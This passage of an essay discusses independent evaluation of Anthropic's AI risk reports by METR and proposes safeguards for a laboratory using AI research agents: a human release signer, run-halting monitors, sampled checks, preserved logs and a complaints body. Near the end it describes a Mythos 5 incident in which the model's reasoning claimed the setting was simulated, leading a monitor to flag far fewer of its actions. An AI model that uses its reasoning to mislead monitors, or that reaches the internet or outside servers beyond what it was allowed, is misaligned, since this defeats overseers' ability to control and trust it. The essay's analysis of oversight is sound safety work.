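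Despite the shared rating, the difference matters because it affects whether a more capable model would be safe. If good safeguards keep the risk low, the company may be able to build a somewhat more capable model safely, but if the risk is low because the current model has limited ability, the next one could remove that protection. The reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than an outside reader could have known from the public evidence.

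Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. An examiner can therefore improve a company's argument as well as criticize it.

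In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get employee-like access, to narrow the gap between what the company and its evaluators know. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that under the new terms the company can't veto publication and can redact only a few kinds of information agreed in advance. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

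Outside assessors can get more access without the public learning more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR where they previously had to trust Anthropic, but METR could at least list the important evidence it was not allowed to discuss.

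METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, a conclusion the company might have found awkward. METR can also assess several companies that would never show each other their files. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

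Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that the company can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit.

The point about authority seems the strongest. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. METR can tell the public that a company's argument is weak, but somebody else has to act on that.

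### Five safeguards and what they cost

Whichever division the battery laboratory chose, it should name one person who can stop a release, and its systems should publish nothing without her approval. She should earn a fixed salary, with no bonus for approving results. If managers overrule or replace her, they should have to explain why to an outside examiner.

She or a colleague on call also needs the power to stop agents during a run. Nobody can watch every step for 34 hours, so they need an automatic alarm. Anthropic says it now has monitors that halt test and training runs when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

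A veto causes delay, and an overly cautious signer will hold up good results as well as bad ones. Research managers would object that a rival might publish first. Some scientists would refuse to sign the agents' work at all. If the laboratory can't find anyone willing to sign, that is a useful warning about the quality of its results.

The signer also needs a limit on how much she can approve. If she can check 40 results a month, the laboratory needs the equivalent of two and a half signers, or it has to release fewer results. The limit should be set in hours of checking, not number of reports. The finance department would object to the extra salaries, and scientists whose agents rarely make mistakes would complain, with some justice, about waiting as long as everyone else.

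When the laboratory can't fully check every result, it can check a sample. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* proposes automated checks for every result, human review of flagged results and random samples, and full review of claims where a mistake would do serious damage. The battery laboratory could use 20 of its monthly checks on the riskiest claims, such as a claim that a battery won't catch fire, and 20 on a random sample of the other 80 results. If eight of those 80 are wrong and a check catches 80% of errors, checking the sample has about an 84% chance of catching at least one.

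Sampling lets the signer learn how often the agents are wrong, but it doesn't fix errors in the results nobody checked. Whenever the sample revealed an error, she could hold the unchecked results until someone found the cause. With agents this unreliable, she would do so in about five months out of six, and managers would certainly object. Sampling also often misses rare errors. If only one of the 80 results were wrong, the sample would reveal it just 20% of the time.

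*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* would also allow lighter checks for agents that have done well in a particular field. This would save a lot of time, but the agents should have to earn that trust again whenever the laboratory switches to a new model. A newer model can be worse at some tasks, as the tests of invented legal citations showed.

The laboratory also has to preserve records of what its agents did, including the analyses they abandoned. In August, Anthropic could find an incident from January only because it had kept the transcripts. The records should also make it possible to read an agent's actions without its explanations. When Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning included the claim that the setting was simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor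 flagged about half. Such reasoning might convince a tired human reviewer just as easily.

Storing logs costs money, and the logs of a medical study would contain private information about patients. Company lawyers might object even more strongly, because someone suing the company could use the logs as evidence. A partial answer is to leave a copy with an outside archive that opens it only for an investigation.

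Outsiders such as Stephen Miller need somewhere to take a complaint. A company may not know whose agent entered its server. A useful complaints body would hear from anyone, have access to the stored records and publish what it found. The dispute over METR's authority suggests that the body also needs powers the laboratory can't withdraw.

*AICID* proposes a nonprofit that would settle disputes over the identifiers of AI scientists. Universities and publishers would fund it through membership fees, and its board would include AI developers as well as academic institutions. A similar organization could hear complaints about findings and agents' conduct. Funders and journals could require laboratories to join, but a company that publishes on its own website could stay out unless a government made it take part.

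AI companies would object to showing outsiders their trade secrets. Academics might not want a tribunal to rule on scientific disagreements, so it would be wise to limit its cases to questions such as whether a laboratory ignored a known error or hid a record. The tribunal could also run short of time, as the signer does, since agents can write complaints as quickly as they write papers.
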